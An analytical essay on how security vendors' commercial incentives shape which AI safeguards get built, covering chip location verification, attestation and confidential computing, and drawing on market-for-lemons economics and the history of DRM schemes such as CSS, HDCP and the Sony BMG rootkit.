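# How the commercial incentives of security vendors shape which AI safeguards get built

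## What AI safeguards are sold, by whom and to whom

AI safeguards are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems or from misuse of the hardware that runs them. Many of those now under discussion are products that for-profit firms ("vendors" below) sell separately or as part of a chip or cloud service. Examples include location checks on exported chips, encrypted computing in the cloud and security audits of datacenters. Vendors build what someone will pay for, but the buyer is often not the party that would be harmed if the safeguard failed.

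On 30 November 2026 the chip designer NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that buy GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) and rent them out. The software lets customers verify which chips they have and where the chips are, for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the software covers over 100,000 datacenter GPUs. That figure is hard to interpret because the announcement gives no start date, list of chip models or total for NVIDIA's fleet, as Voltgrid News pointed out in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

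Nvidia's fleet intelligence software is free, but a Malaysian company that rents out GPUs has to install it on its machines, open its inventory to a foreign regulator and accept any delays that follow. The software protects against the smuggling of advanced chips to China, which worries the US government far more than it worries the company. The company's main reason to adopt it is to get permission to obtain GPUs. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, called the new US export rules for the region "another hurdle" when Martin interviewed him for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). He said his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped get its customers approved for GPUs.

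NVIDIA itself gains continued access to foreign buyers. The announcement came in the week its chief executive was due before Congress, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. But much of the software would have been worth building even without GPU smuggling, because it also helps customers maintain their chips. NVIDIA's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence describes a service that detects overheating, failing memory and idle chips, and gathers anonymous fault data across customers to train failure-prediction models.

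### How a chip proves what it is

Most products in this market depend on a chip that can sign messages with a key that cannot leave the chip. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret number into fuses in each chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this works on NVIDIA's H100 and concluded that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the number.

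An auditor might want to check whether a machine in Malaysia contains the GPU listed on the invoice. The auditor's server sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a key that traces back to the burned-in secret, and returns the signature. The server checks the signature against a matching public key, which anyone may hold, and against certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. A fake chip can't compute a valid signature, and replaying an old one fails because the server sends a different number each time.

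The root of trust is the component that all later checks depend on, which here is the secret key and the fixed code around it. If the key leaks, every check that relies on it becomes worthless, and a software update cannot change the fuses.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can check. The chip signs the challenge together with measurements, which are short fingerprints of its firmware. *RFC 9334*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the standard names for the parties. The device is the attester, a verifier evaluates its evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. With Fleet Intelligence, the GPU is the attester and the verifier is an NVIDIA service, which compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA's own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. The customer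 is the relying party, and BIS relies on the result indirectly.

Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow one party to fill several roles, as NVIDIA does here. But a regulator who accepts the verdict is trusting NVIDIA for the chip, the key, the reference values and the judgement. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that runs on the customer's machine, so that part can be inspected, but the regulator must still trust NVIDIA for the rest. NVIDIA supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so owners of the older Hopper generation get the health monitoring without it.

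A signature proves a chip's identity but not its location, so servers at known locations time how long the chip takes to answer. Internet signals travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, or about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but nobody can make it look closer, as GeoComply, a seller of location checks, explains in *The Chip Security Act* (2026).

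All of this holds only within a threat model, a statement of which attackers and which attacks a product is meant to resist. Gu and colleagues set out the one for encrypted computing on NVIDIA GPUs. The attacker may control the host computer's operating system, tamper with traffic on its way to the GPU, load different firmware or pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes opening the chip package to probe the silicon, and refusing service. Those limits are sensible for a cloud customer who worries that the operator will look at its data. An export inspector faces a different opponent, one who owns the chip, has unlimited time and can switch the reporting off. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's description of the program as "customer-installed", so the customer can presumably remove it. The inspector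 would then have to decide what a lack of reports means.

### The products, and who pays for them

Location verification means checking where a chip is after sale, through inspection, certification or the timing signals described above. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips and is a candidate for inclusion in this year's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

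Attestation is also sold as a separate product. The start-up Lucid, whose service is still in an invitation-only trial, sells it to companies that deploy AI applications. These companies' users get a certificate, the "AI Passport", that identifies the model and the safety checks in operation. The developer pays, and Lucid says users, enterprises and regulators are among those who benefit.

Confidential computing uses hardware isolation and encryption to keep data hidden from a machine's operator while it is being processed. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, it protects a user's prompts, the model's output and the model itself, both in GPU memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Of all these products, it has the most ordinary market, because customers pay for it to protect their own data.

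Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them takes encryption, access controls and guarded buildings. Published security levels grade these defences by how strong an attacker they should stop. The AI developer pays for this protection because the weights may be its most valuable property. But a thief could also use a stolen model to attack third parties, and their losses would not appear in the developer's accounts.

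Audits and certificates are the least technical safeguards sold. A laboratory or auditor certifies that a product or organisation meets a written standard. The company being examined usually pays, and its customers and regulators rely on the finding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes current evaluations of AI models as cumbersome, expensive and largely dependent on trust. A developer may have to hand its model to an outside auditor, and afterwards nobody can be sure that the model on sale is the one that passed.

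| Product | Who sells it | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Chipmakers; location specialists such as GeoComply | Chip buyers, in effort and disclosure; chipmakers, for development | Export-control agencies; chipmakers, if the checks keep markets open |
| Attestation | Chipmakers; verification firms such as Lucid | Chip buyers, in the price of the chip; developers of AI applications | Whoever relies on the report: a user, a regulator, the chip's owner |
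| Confidential computing | Chipmakers, through cloud companies | The cloud company's customer | The same customer, and the people whose data it holds |
| Protection of model weights | Chipmakers, cloud companies, security firms | The AI developer | The developer; possible victims of a stolen model |
| Audits and certificates | Auditors and test laboratories | The company under examination | Its customers and regulators |

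How hard buyers press for quality also depends on the market. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) expect governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers of AI than consumers. Consumers often cannot judge what they are getting, and some of the risk falls on other people. When an AI company uses a model only internally, there is no outside customer to make demands, so Gertz and Kilcrease want companies to be required to tell the government about the most severe risks from internal use.

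### Four kinds of seller

Chipmakers come first because everyone else builds on their keys. They earn their money from chips, so a safeguard is to them a feature that helps sales or a cost that hurts them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* has a good example from Infineon, a maker of small control chips. In 2020 the company worked out what it would take to embed location tracking, using secure rooms for the final programming and testing. A $2 chip would have become a $5 chip. Infineon dropped the idea and settled for a cryptographic proof of origin. (On an AI GPU, which costs thousands of times as much, nobody would notice three dollars, so the example says more about cheap chips than about NVIDIA's choices.)

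Specialist verification firms make their money from the checking itself. GeoComply already has location software on more than 200 million devices, and it urges Congress to pass the Chip Security Act in the same document that explains signal timing. This commercial interest doesn't make the physics wrong, but the document covers the difficulties only briefly, as a reader should expect. Specialists also depend on the chipmakers. The evidence a user can download in Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* includes a certificate chain that ends at the hardware vendor's root, so Lucid's proof can be no better than the chip it relies on.

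Cloud companies both buy and sell AI safeguards. They buy chips, with any reporting duties the chipmaker attaches, and rent out computing with added security features. Their position is odd in confidential computing, because they offer customers protection from an attacker who might be the cloud company itself. They also cannot supply this protection alone. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version works only with a matching technology in the main processor, such as Intel's or AMD's.

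Auditors and certifiers sell findings, and they don't need secret keys or build hardware. Their findings are valuable only as long as outsiders believe them, but the paying client usually wants to pass the assessment.

Sellers' views of a safeguard tend to match what they sell. Semiconductor Engineering asked several firms about location checks. Scott Best of Rambus, which supplies security processors for chips, described how a private datacenter could fake the timing servers. He called the problem solvable and said part of the solution was a security processor "like ours". Mike Borza of Synopsys, discussing chips that track their own position by radio or network signals, expected huge costs and said determined users could easily defeat the system. Each may be right about the design he had in mind.

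### Overbuilt, underbuilt and locked in

A safeguard is overbuilt when vendors supply it beyond the point where the harm it prevents justifies the cost, given other uses for the money. Evidence of this would be spending that grows while the number of successful attacks stays flat, or customers who drop the product and suffer no more harm than those who keep it. The number of products or rules alone proves little. Lucid advertises evidence for more than 36 regulatory frameworks, which shows that buyers face many checklists but not whether each additional one makes anyone safer.

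A safeguard is underbuilt when more spending on it would prevent more harm than it costs. One sign is a known attack with an affordable remedy that nobody supplies. Location checks for AI chips seemed to fit this description in 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reaching China in three months. The price of smuggled chips does not measure the harm they do, and the estimate leaves out what NVIDIA feared most, the loss of foreign customers who distrust a tracked chip. Even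 with generous allowances for both, the gap is wide enough that location checks were probably underbuilt.

The Institute for Progress makes a similar but broader claim about workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing, such as the size of a training run. It argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to develop the hardware for this in time, and proposes a three-year public programme costing around $30 million. The argument rests mostly on an analogy with other public goods that markets undersupply. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is some evidence against it, since there a chipmaker did build a location check, but NVIDIA made the check compulsory only when Congress was already asking questions.

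A safeguard is locked in when people keep using it because replacing it costs too much, even where a better option exists. A telling sign is that buyers starting from scratch choose the newer option, while those with existing equipment, contracts or certificates stay with the old one and can say what leaving would cost them. Long use alone is not evidence of lock-in, because old products are sometimes good. In hardware, this split between buyers can take years to appear, because the key that NVIDIA burns into a chip stays there until the owner scraps it.

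## Why sellers favour security that buyers can see

Buyers of security products usually don't know how well the products work, so they can't tell whether a safeguard is overbuilt or underbuilt. They can count features, look at a dashboard and compare prices, but they tend to learn how well a product holds up against a capable attacker only after an attack. Economists have studied markets with this problem since 1970, and their work explains a good deal about what security vendors choose to build.

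### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their car is good or a lemon (a bad car), but buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies the argument to security products, and illustrates it with a market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

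With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Nobody trades even if buyers offer more, because average quality rises only half as fast as the price.

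A vendor that spends an extra year hardening its product can say that the product is secure, but its competitors say the same about theirs. Anderson and Moore conclude in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they can't measure, so vendors gain little by providing it.

Even banks, which have money at stake and staff to protect it, struggled to tell good security products from mediocre ones. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a study of how people had robbed cash machines, found that very few banks could do so. One bank owned a proper security module, a locked-down computer that keeps secret keys away from the bank's own programmers, but its purchasing rules allowed only one IBM model of terminal, which didn't work with the module. A contractor lent the bank a laptop, and senior managers used it to create a key shared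 with Visa. The laptop recorded everything they typed. The contractor later used the recording to decrypt the key that protected every customer's PIN, though he said he did it only for fun.

The equipment makers worried most about sophisticated technical attacks. Among the cases Anderson collected, only two such attacks had led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation blunders. He attributed much of this misplaced focus to habits the industry had imported from the military, so it is only partial evidence for the lemons argument. But customers can't correct a vendor that prepares for the wrong attacks if they can't tell which attacks matter.

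### When the seller cannot judge either

Akerlof's argument needs a seller who knows the truth. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, doubts that security vendors do. His example is a burglar alarm. The owner can test that it beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to try it wouldn't settle the matter, since the next burglar may be better or may look for a different gap. The manufacturer has no advantage here, because it doesn't know the next burglar either. Grigg sorts markets by who can judge the goods:

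| | Buyer can judge | Buyer cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller can judge** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller cannot judge** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer) | Silver bullets (security) |

Grigg thinks buyers in the last cell choose whatever protects them from blame. A breached company loses what the attacker took and also gets bad publicity, which its competitors may encourage by pointing to a precaution they took and it didn't. Suppose three companies each use a different product, A, B or C. Whichever one is breached looks negligent for lacking the other two. If all three products together cost less than the blame, each company buys all three. After that, a company that drops one is exposed to blame again, and a company that proposes a fourth is asking all its competitors to spend more, so they have reason to ridicule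 the idea. The resulting set is called best practices, and a product can get into it largely by chance. Anderson had noticed the same motive in managers who knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers because nobody gets fired for it.

Grigg offers this as a set of hypotheses, supported mostly by anecdotes. Better evidence appeared later in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), which quotes Forrester research for Microsoft and the security firm RSA. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That supports the claim that buyers can't tell how well their security works, but it can't show whether sellers can, as the post concedes. The herding argument also has a gap. When Grigg posted a draft online as iang (2006), a reader objected that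 herding need not produce a single herd. If different industries or countries settle on different sets of products, someone could at least compare their results.

The difference between lemons and silver bullets matters most for remedies. An owner who knows that a car is good can offer a guarantee cheaply, and buyers can infer the car's quality from the offer. A vendor that doesn't know how strong its product is would be gambling if it offered one, and forcing it to disclose everything it knows wouldn't help much. AI safeguards seem to involve both problems. NVIDIA knows the design of the security processor that Gu and colleagues had to work out from outside the company, so its customers face a lemons problem about that design. But nobody, including NVIDIA, can know how many smugglers a location check will stop until smugglers have tried to get round it.

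### Harm that falls on someone else

Better information would not help when a buyer already understands the danger but doesn't suffer from it. Some attacks flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked home computers. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines being used in such an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. In Moore and Anderson's (2011) example of medical records, hospital directors and insurers choose the systems, and they care more about account management and cost control than about patients' privacy.

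Cash machines are the best-known comparison of what happens when the law places losses on different parties. In the United States, a court believed a customer who said she had not made a withdrawal over Citibank's experts, who said she must have. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. Some customers lied, which cost the average American bank an estimated $15,000 a year, according to Anderson's 1993 study. When customers of British banks complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In June 1992 the responsible minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. The admitted rate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in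 refunds, as Anderson (2015) recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*. Anderson's own guess was about 1 in 10,000.

The American banks stood to lose more from fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers bore the burden of proof. Yet according to Anderson's 2001 paper, the American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore explain this as moral hazard, which means carelessness by people who don't bear the consequences. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy. The 2001 paper adds a mechanism that may be just as important. British banks turned complaints away, so they had no central record of them and couldn't see patterns of fraud.

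The claim that American banks got more security for less money rests largely on the judgement of Anderson, whom the plaintiffs in the British lawsuit had retained as an expert. His 1993 study describes failures in detail but gives no comparable figures for what banks in the two countries spent, and the countries differed in more than their refund rules. The claim is plausible, and the American refund rule clearly didn't ruin the banks, but the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of the effect.

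### Why measures pile up

Fear of blame gives a company a reason to keep the same precautions as its competitors. Evidence also rarely persuades it to drop one, because a claim that a precaution is necessary can't be disproved. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes such claims from claims that a measure is sufficient. If a vendor says its product is sufficient to stop an attack, one successful attack proves it wrong. If the vendor says that anyone without the product is insecure, a critic would have to find a system that is secure without it. No observation can establish that a system is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley, who works at Microsoft Research, used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove that the password was secure.

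The milder claim that a measure "improves security" is hardly easier to test. If companies with the measure and companies without it suffer the same losses, its defenders can answer that it is a backup for when the main defence fails, that the attack is rare, or that attackers have an easier way in for now. Herley compares such measures to lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. These answers are often correct, so critics can't just dismiss them.

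The list of recommended security measures can therefore grow after new attacks, but it can't shrink just because years pass without one. Users are told to make passwords long and complex, never reuse them, never write them down and change them regularly. Herley could find no organisation that backed this advice with evidence of better outcomes. Someone with 100 accounts who used a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. It is also unclear which rules to follow first, since 231 security experts in a survey Herley cites disagreed widely about the importance of common advice.

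This suits vendors, who have to justify a product only once. Unnecessary safeguards are most wasteful when their costs recur. A monitoring system that nobody needed takes up staff time every week, but even if a mathematical proof that a piece of code is correct turns out to be unnecessary, its owner pays for it only once.

Herley's solution is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For a location check on AI chips, a testable claim might be that surprise inspections will find fewer missing chips in datacenters that use the check than in similar ones that don't. If inspections found the same number in both, the seller's claim would be refuted. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising security claims in response to counterexamples, as scientists revise theories. That should make products stronger, because a successful attack is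 a counterexample to the claim that a product is enough to keep a system secure. It would do less to eliminate unnecessary products, because the counterexample needed is a system that is secure without the product, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

Consistent with Herley's argument, a company can drop a measure because it costs more than any loss it could plausibly prevent. But someone has to judge which attacks are likely, and if a breach follows, that person has to explain why the company lacked something all its competitors had.

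### A vendor with two things to build

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be the better contract, even when the available measure is good.

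A much simpler version of their model fits a security vendor. The vendor chooses an amount v of visible features, such as dashboards, reports and supported standards, and an amount h of hidden strength, meaning resistance to an attacker who studies the product. Building them costs (v² + h²)/2, so each additional unit is more expensive than the last. Buyers pay 10v + 10sh, where s is the share of hidden strength they can observe. The product prevents harm worth 4v + 10h, counting everyone who might suffer it. The numbers are illustrative.

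The vendor maximises its profit:

10v + 10sh − (v² + h²)/2

An extra unit of features brings in 10 and costs v, the amount already built, so the vendor stops at v = 10. An extra unit of strength brings in 10s, where s is the share of strength buyers can observe, and costs h, the amount already built, so the vendor stops at h = 10s. If buyers can observe a tenth of the strength, s = 0.1 and h = 1. The vendor takes in 101, spends 50.5 and keeps 50.5. The product prevents harm worth 50 but costs 50.5 to build, so its net social value is −0.5. Society would do best with v = 4 and h = 10, which would prevent harm worth 116 at a cost of 58, for a net value of 58.

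Buyers who pay 10 for a feature that prevents harm worth 4 may be overestimating its value, but they may also be getting other benefits. A visible feature can protect a manager from blame, satisfy a customer's checklist or, as with the Malaysian buyers of NVIDIA's chips, help buyers get permission for the purchase.

The shortfall of 58.5 has two parts. Excess features account for 18 and missing strength for 40.5. Changing s affects only the second part:

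| Share of strength buyers can observe (s) | Features (v) | Strength (h) | Vendor's profit | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 50.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 53.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 |

Society gains most from the early increases in s, when the vendor gains least. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.25 adds about 12 to social value, roughly as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, but the first increase adds less than 3 to profit while the second adds 37.5. A vendor whose buyers see almost nothing therefore has little reason to become more open, while one whose buyers already see a lot may push for more openness. Outside pressure is probably most useful at the start. Even at s = 1, net value reaches only 40, because better information about strength doesn't reduce the excess features.

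In the model, harm to third parties has much the same effect as buyers' ignorance. If half of the harm from weak security falls on outsiders, and buyers pay only to avoid their own half, then a buyer who sees everything gets a product with h = 5, the same as if half the strength were invisible. The two effects multiply, so if s = 0.1 as well, h falls to 0.5 and the net value to about −5.

Several things can help buyers judge how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore cite research showing that vendors fix flaws faster when outsiders publish them. Attacks increased, but reported flaws declined over time. A market in newly discovered flaws would also help, because the price of a flaw partly reflects how hard it is to find. Two firms were already buying flaws in 2006, but they kept their prices secret and could have profited by leaking the flaws to harm non-subscribers. Insurers could compare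 losses among customers using different products, but cyber-insurance was a small market at the time, partly because one worm can hit thousands of policyholders at once. Certificates could also help buyers if the issuers have reason to be strict.

Laws can also force companies to disclose breaches. Grigg describes a Californian law that made companies tell people when their identity data had leaked. After the data broker Choicepoint disclosed a large breach in 2005, its share price dipped, and a wave of similar disclosures followed within a month. Such evidence is useful even if sellers know as little as Grigg believes, because it comes from what attackers did rather than from what a vendor knew.

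The model understates how much vendors neglect strength, because it treats the cost of features and the cost of strength as separate. A higher price for features therefore never takes an engineer away from security work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the two tasks compete for the same attention. If the cost here were (v + h)²/2 instead, the vendor would put everything into features for any s below 1, choosing v = 10 and h = 0, for a net value of −10. A real vendor is presumably somewhere between the two cases.

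The model also assumes that the vendor knows h, that buyers never learn from experience and that no competitor undercuts the price. It treats total protection as the sum of its parts, but attackers look for the weakest point. Anderson and Moore note that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, and one bad hole might make the remaining features and strength worthless. The model also leaves out risk, which is central to Holmstrom and Milgrom's own analysis. They credit the economist George Baker with a version closer to this one, in which effort is misdirected only because the measure imperfectly reflects what the buyer wants.

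### What profit-seeking suppliers do well

Few companies could build these products for themselves. Vendors told Anderson, or would have told him, that real security experts were so scarce that most customers could get their knowledge only through a product. He thought the products were often the wrong ones, but he didn't dispute the scarcity. Removing the profit motive wouldn't make quality visible. The same study reports that military organisations, which weren't selling anything, had suffered the same kinds of failure as the banks.

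Scale is the strongest argument for commercial supply. Anderson points out that the first copy of a chip or a program may cost millions and later copies cost very little, so a vendor with many customers can afford work that none of them could pay for alone. When safeguards go unbuilt because of their cost, scale solves the problem. Scale also rewards the firm that reaches the market first, and Anderson considers it perfectly rational for such a firm to ship early and fix the security in a later version.

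A fall in all costs helps only if the market already rewards the right things. If all costs in the model halve when s = 0.1, the vendor doubles both v and h, and the net value falls from −0.5 to −1 because society gets twice as much of a product that wasn't worth building. When s = 0.5, the same change doubles the net value from 27.5 to 55. If only strength becomes cheaper, society gains even at s = 0.1, where the net value rises to 9. A cheaper way to test a chip's defences is therefore worth more than a cheaper way to produce reports about them.

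Anderson and Moore cite evidence that a company's share price is more likely to fall after a breach if confidential information leaked. For privacy breaches the evidence was weaker, and prices later recovered. This evidence is about the companies that were breached, not the vendors whose products failed to stop the attackers. A vendor's reputation suffers only if its customer can work out which product was to blame and is willing to say so in public.

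Repeat sales give a vendor reason to maintain quality if buyers learn about the product between purchases. Someone who buys a spam filter finds out within a week how good it is. A buyer of protection against the theft of model weights may renew the contract for ten years without an attempted theft, or without noticing a successful one, and learn very little about the product. The profit motive works better here when someone can make a business of judging quality, as merchants do in Akerlof's account. A dealer who can recognise a good car and guarantee it can earn up to the difference between what the car is worth to the owner and to the buyer, and the collapsed trade resumes. Akerlof also warned that the institutions that solve this problem tend to be large, and that their power can also do harm.

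Security is easiest to sell when it protects the buyer. SSH, for logging in to distant computers, and IPsec, for encrypting network traffic, both spread widely. Anderson and Moore attribute their success to the benefit each company got from adopting them, whatever other companies did. More secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems needed many organisations to act together, and in 2006 their supporters were still trying to get them adopted. Like SSH, confidential computing benefits each company that adopts it regardless of what others do, but location checks on chips don't.

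## How the paying customer decides who counts as the attacker: copy protection

Digital rights management (DRM) technology restricts what the owner of a device can do with copyrighted material. Film studios, record labels and game publishers pay for it because they worry that customers will copy what they buy. The attacker in a DRM vendor's threat model is therefore the person who owns the computer or DVD player. That person faces other threats, such as viruses and snooping, but nobody pays the DRM vendor to deal with them.

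Copy protection is also harder than ordinary encryption. When two people encrypt their emails, both want to keep the key from strangers. But a DVD player has to contain the key that decrypts the film, so the vendor has to hide the key from the player's owner, who can take the player apart.

### Three schemes for protecting films

The film and electronics industries launched the DVD in 1996 with an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed manufacturer received a player key. A disc carried the encrypted film and about 400 copies of the disc's own key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player used its player key to decrypt the matching copy, then used the disc key to decrypt the film.

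The keys gave the studios power over manufacturers as well as viewers. Manufacturers could not build a player without a key, and to get one they had to sign a licence that also required players to enforce region codes. These codes stopped a disc bought in Japan from playing on an American machine, a restriction unrelated to copying. Meanwhile, a pirate with a pressing plant could make playable copies by duplicating a disc bit for bit, encryption included.

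In 1999 programmers found a poorly hidden key in the DVD player made by the software company Xing. That October a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew online released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The licensing body could leave Xing's key off future discs, but it would still unlock the discs already in shops and homes. The cipher was also weak, with keys only 40 bits long, so trying them all would take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts. Within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson had found a way to recover a disc's key without any player key in about 34 million (2²⁵) steps, which an ordinary PC could do in under a minute.

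The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which arrived with HD DVD and Blu-ray discs in 2006, had learned from this. They used 128-bit keys and gave each player its own set, so the licensing body could shut out one compromised player and leave the rest working. In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 published a tool that decrypted HD DVDs using keys that a software player had left in a PC's memory. In February 2007 another hacker extracted a key that worked on every disc released up to then. The licensing body revoked it in April, and by the end of May hackers had published a replacement. Revocation worked as designed, but it protected only new discs, and only briefly.

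High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel introduced in 2000, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. The licensing body keeps a secret symmetric table S of 40 × 40 numbers. It gives each device a public list v of twenty 1s and twenty 0s, and a private list k = Sv. When player A meets screen B, they swap public lists. The player multiplies its private list by the screen's public one, and the screen does the reverse:

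k_A · v_B = v_A · S · v_B = k_B · v_A

Because S is symmetric, both devices get the same number, which they use as a key without ever having sent it over the cable.

Each private list is a set of linear equations about S, so anyone who extracts the lists of about 40 devices can solve for the whole table. They can then make valid keys for devices that never existed, and revoking those keys is useless because they can always make more. Scott Crosby and four colleagues published this attack in 2001. Manufacturers kept building HDCP into televisions, and in September 2010 someone posted the table online. Intel confirmed that it was genuine. By then the licensing body couldn't simply withdraw the scheme, because millions of televisions supported nothing else.

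### The Sony BMG discs

Record labels had a worse starting point than film studios. Music CDs had no encryption, and any new disc had to play on CD players that people already owned. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, tried to protect its CDs with software that installed itself on the customer's PC. It bought two products from start-ups, XCP from First4Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm. According to a class action complaint that Halderman and Felten cite in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), XCP shipped on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on 37 Sony titles and more than 20 million discs.

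When a customer put one of these discs into a Windows PC, a feature called autorun started the vendor's software. XCP displayed a licence agreement and, while the customer read it, checked for nearly 200 known copying programs. It ejected the disc if one was still running after 30 seconds. Once the customer agreed, XCP installed a driver that replaced the music with random noise whenever an unapproved program tried to read the disc. MediaMax installed its driver before showing the agreement and left it there even if the customer declined. Both products also reported to a server which album the customer was playing.

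The disc's copy protection was easy to bypass. Holding down Shift while inserting the disc stopped the software from starting, and so did covering the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. A customer could also delete the driver after it was installed. First4Internet responded with a rootkit, a kind of program that intruders use to conceal themselves. It hid every file and process whose name began with a certain five-character prefix. Other programs could use the same prefix to hide, and at least two Trojan horses did.

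Mark Russinovich, an expert on Windows internals, found the rootkit on his own computer while testing a detector he had co-written. He described it on his blog on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs after a public outcry. The vendors released removal tools, but both left behind a component that let any website run arbitrary code on the customer's machine. Halderman and Felten also found that the first patch for a separate flaw in MediaMax could set off the attack it was meant to prevent.

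They explain the episode through the business models of the companies involved. Sony BMG could not hope to stop file sharing, since one unprotected copy would supply the whole world and every commercially valuable song was online by its release date. It could hinder copying between friends, charge for extra uses and advertise in the player program. Another part of Sony sold music players in competition with Apple, and the protected discs didn't work with the iPod. (So many customers complained about this that Sony BMG sent out instructions for getting round its own protection.)

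The vendors had an additional motive because their software, once installed, controlled every disc that carried the vendor's mark, whichever label had released it. Each PC with the software therefore made the product more attractive to other labels. A start-up also has little reputation to lose, so it can take risks that would alarm a famous brand. Sony BMG could have insisted on safer software if it had known what it was buying, but like most security buyers, it couldn't see inside the product.

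This account fits the facts well, although it relies on inference about motives. Halderman and Felten allow that some of MediaMax's behaviour may have come from poor testing. The rootkit is hard to explain that way, and so is the original procedure for removing XCP, which required users to fill in two online forms, wait several days for an email on two occasions, and run a removal program that worked only on one computer for a limited time.

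Under the class action settlement, buyers of XCP discs could exchange them and receive either three free album downloads or one download plus $7.50. In December 2006 Sony BMG agreed to pay California and Texas $750,000 each and about 40 other states $4.25 million in total. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission the next month let customers claim up to $150 for computer repairs. The payments to the states come to roughly 23 cents per disc. The recall, refunds and lawyers presumably cost far more, but these sums alone still seem unlikely to deter a company of that size.

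### Legal force for weak locks

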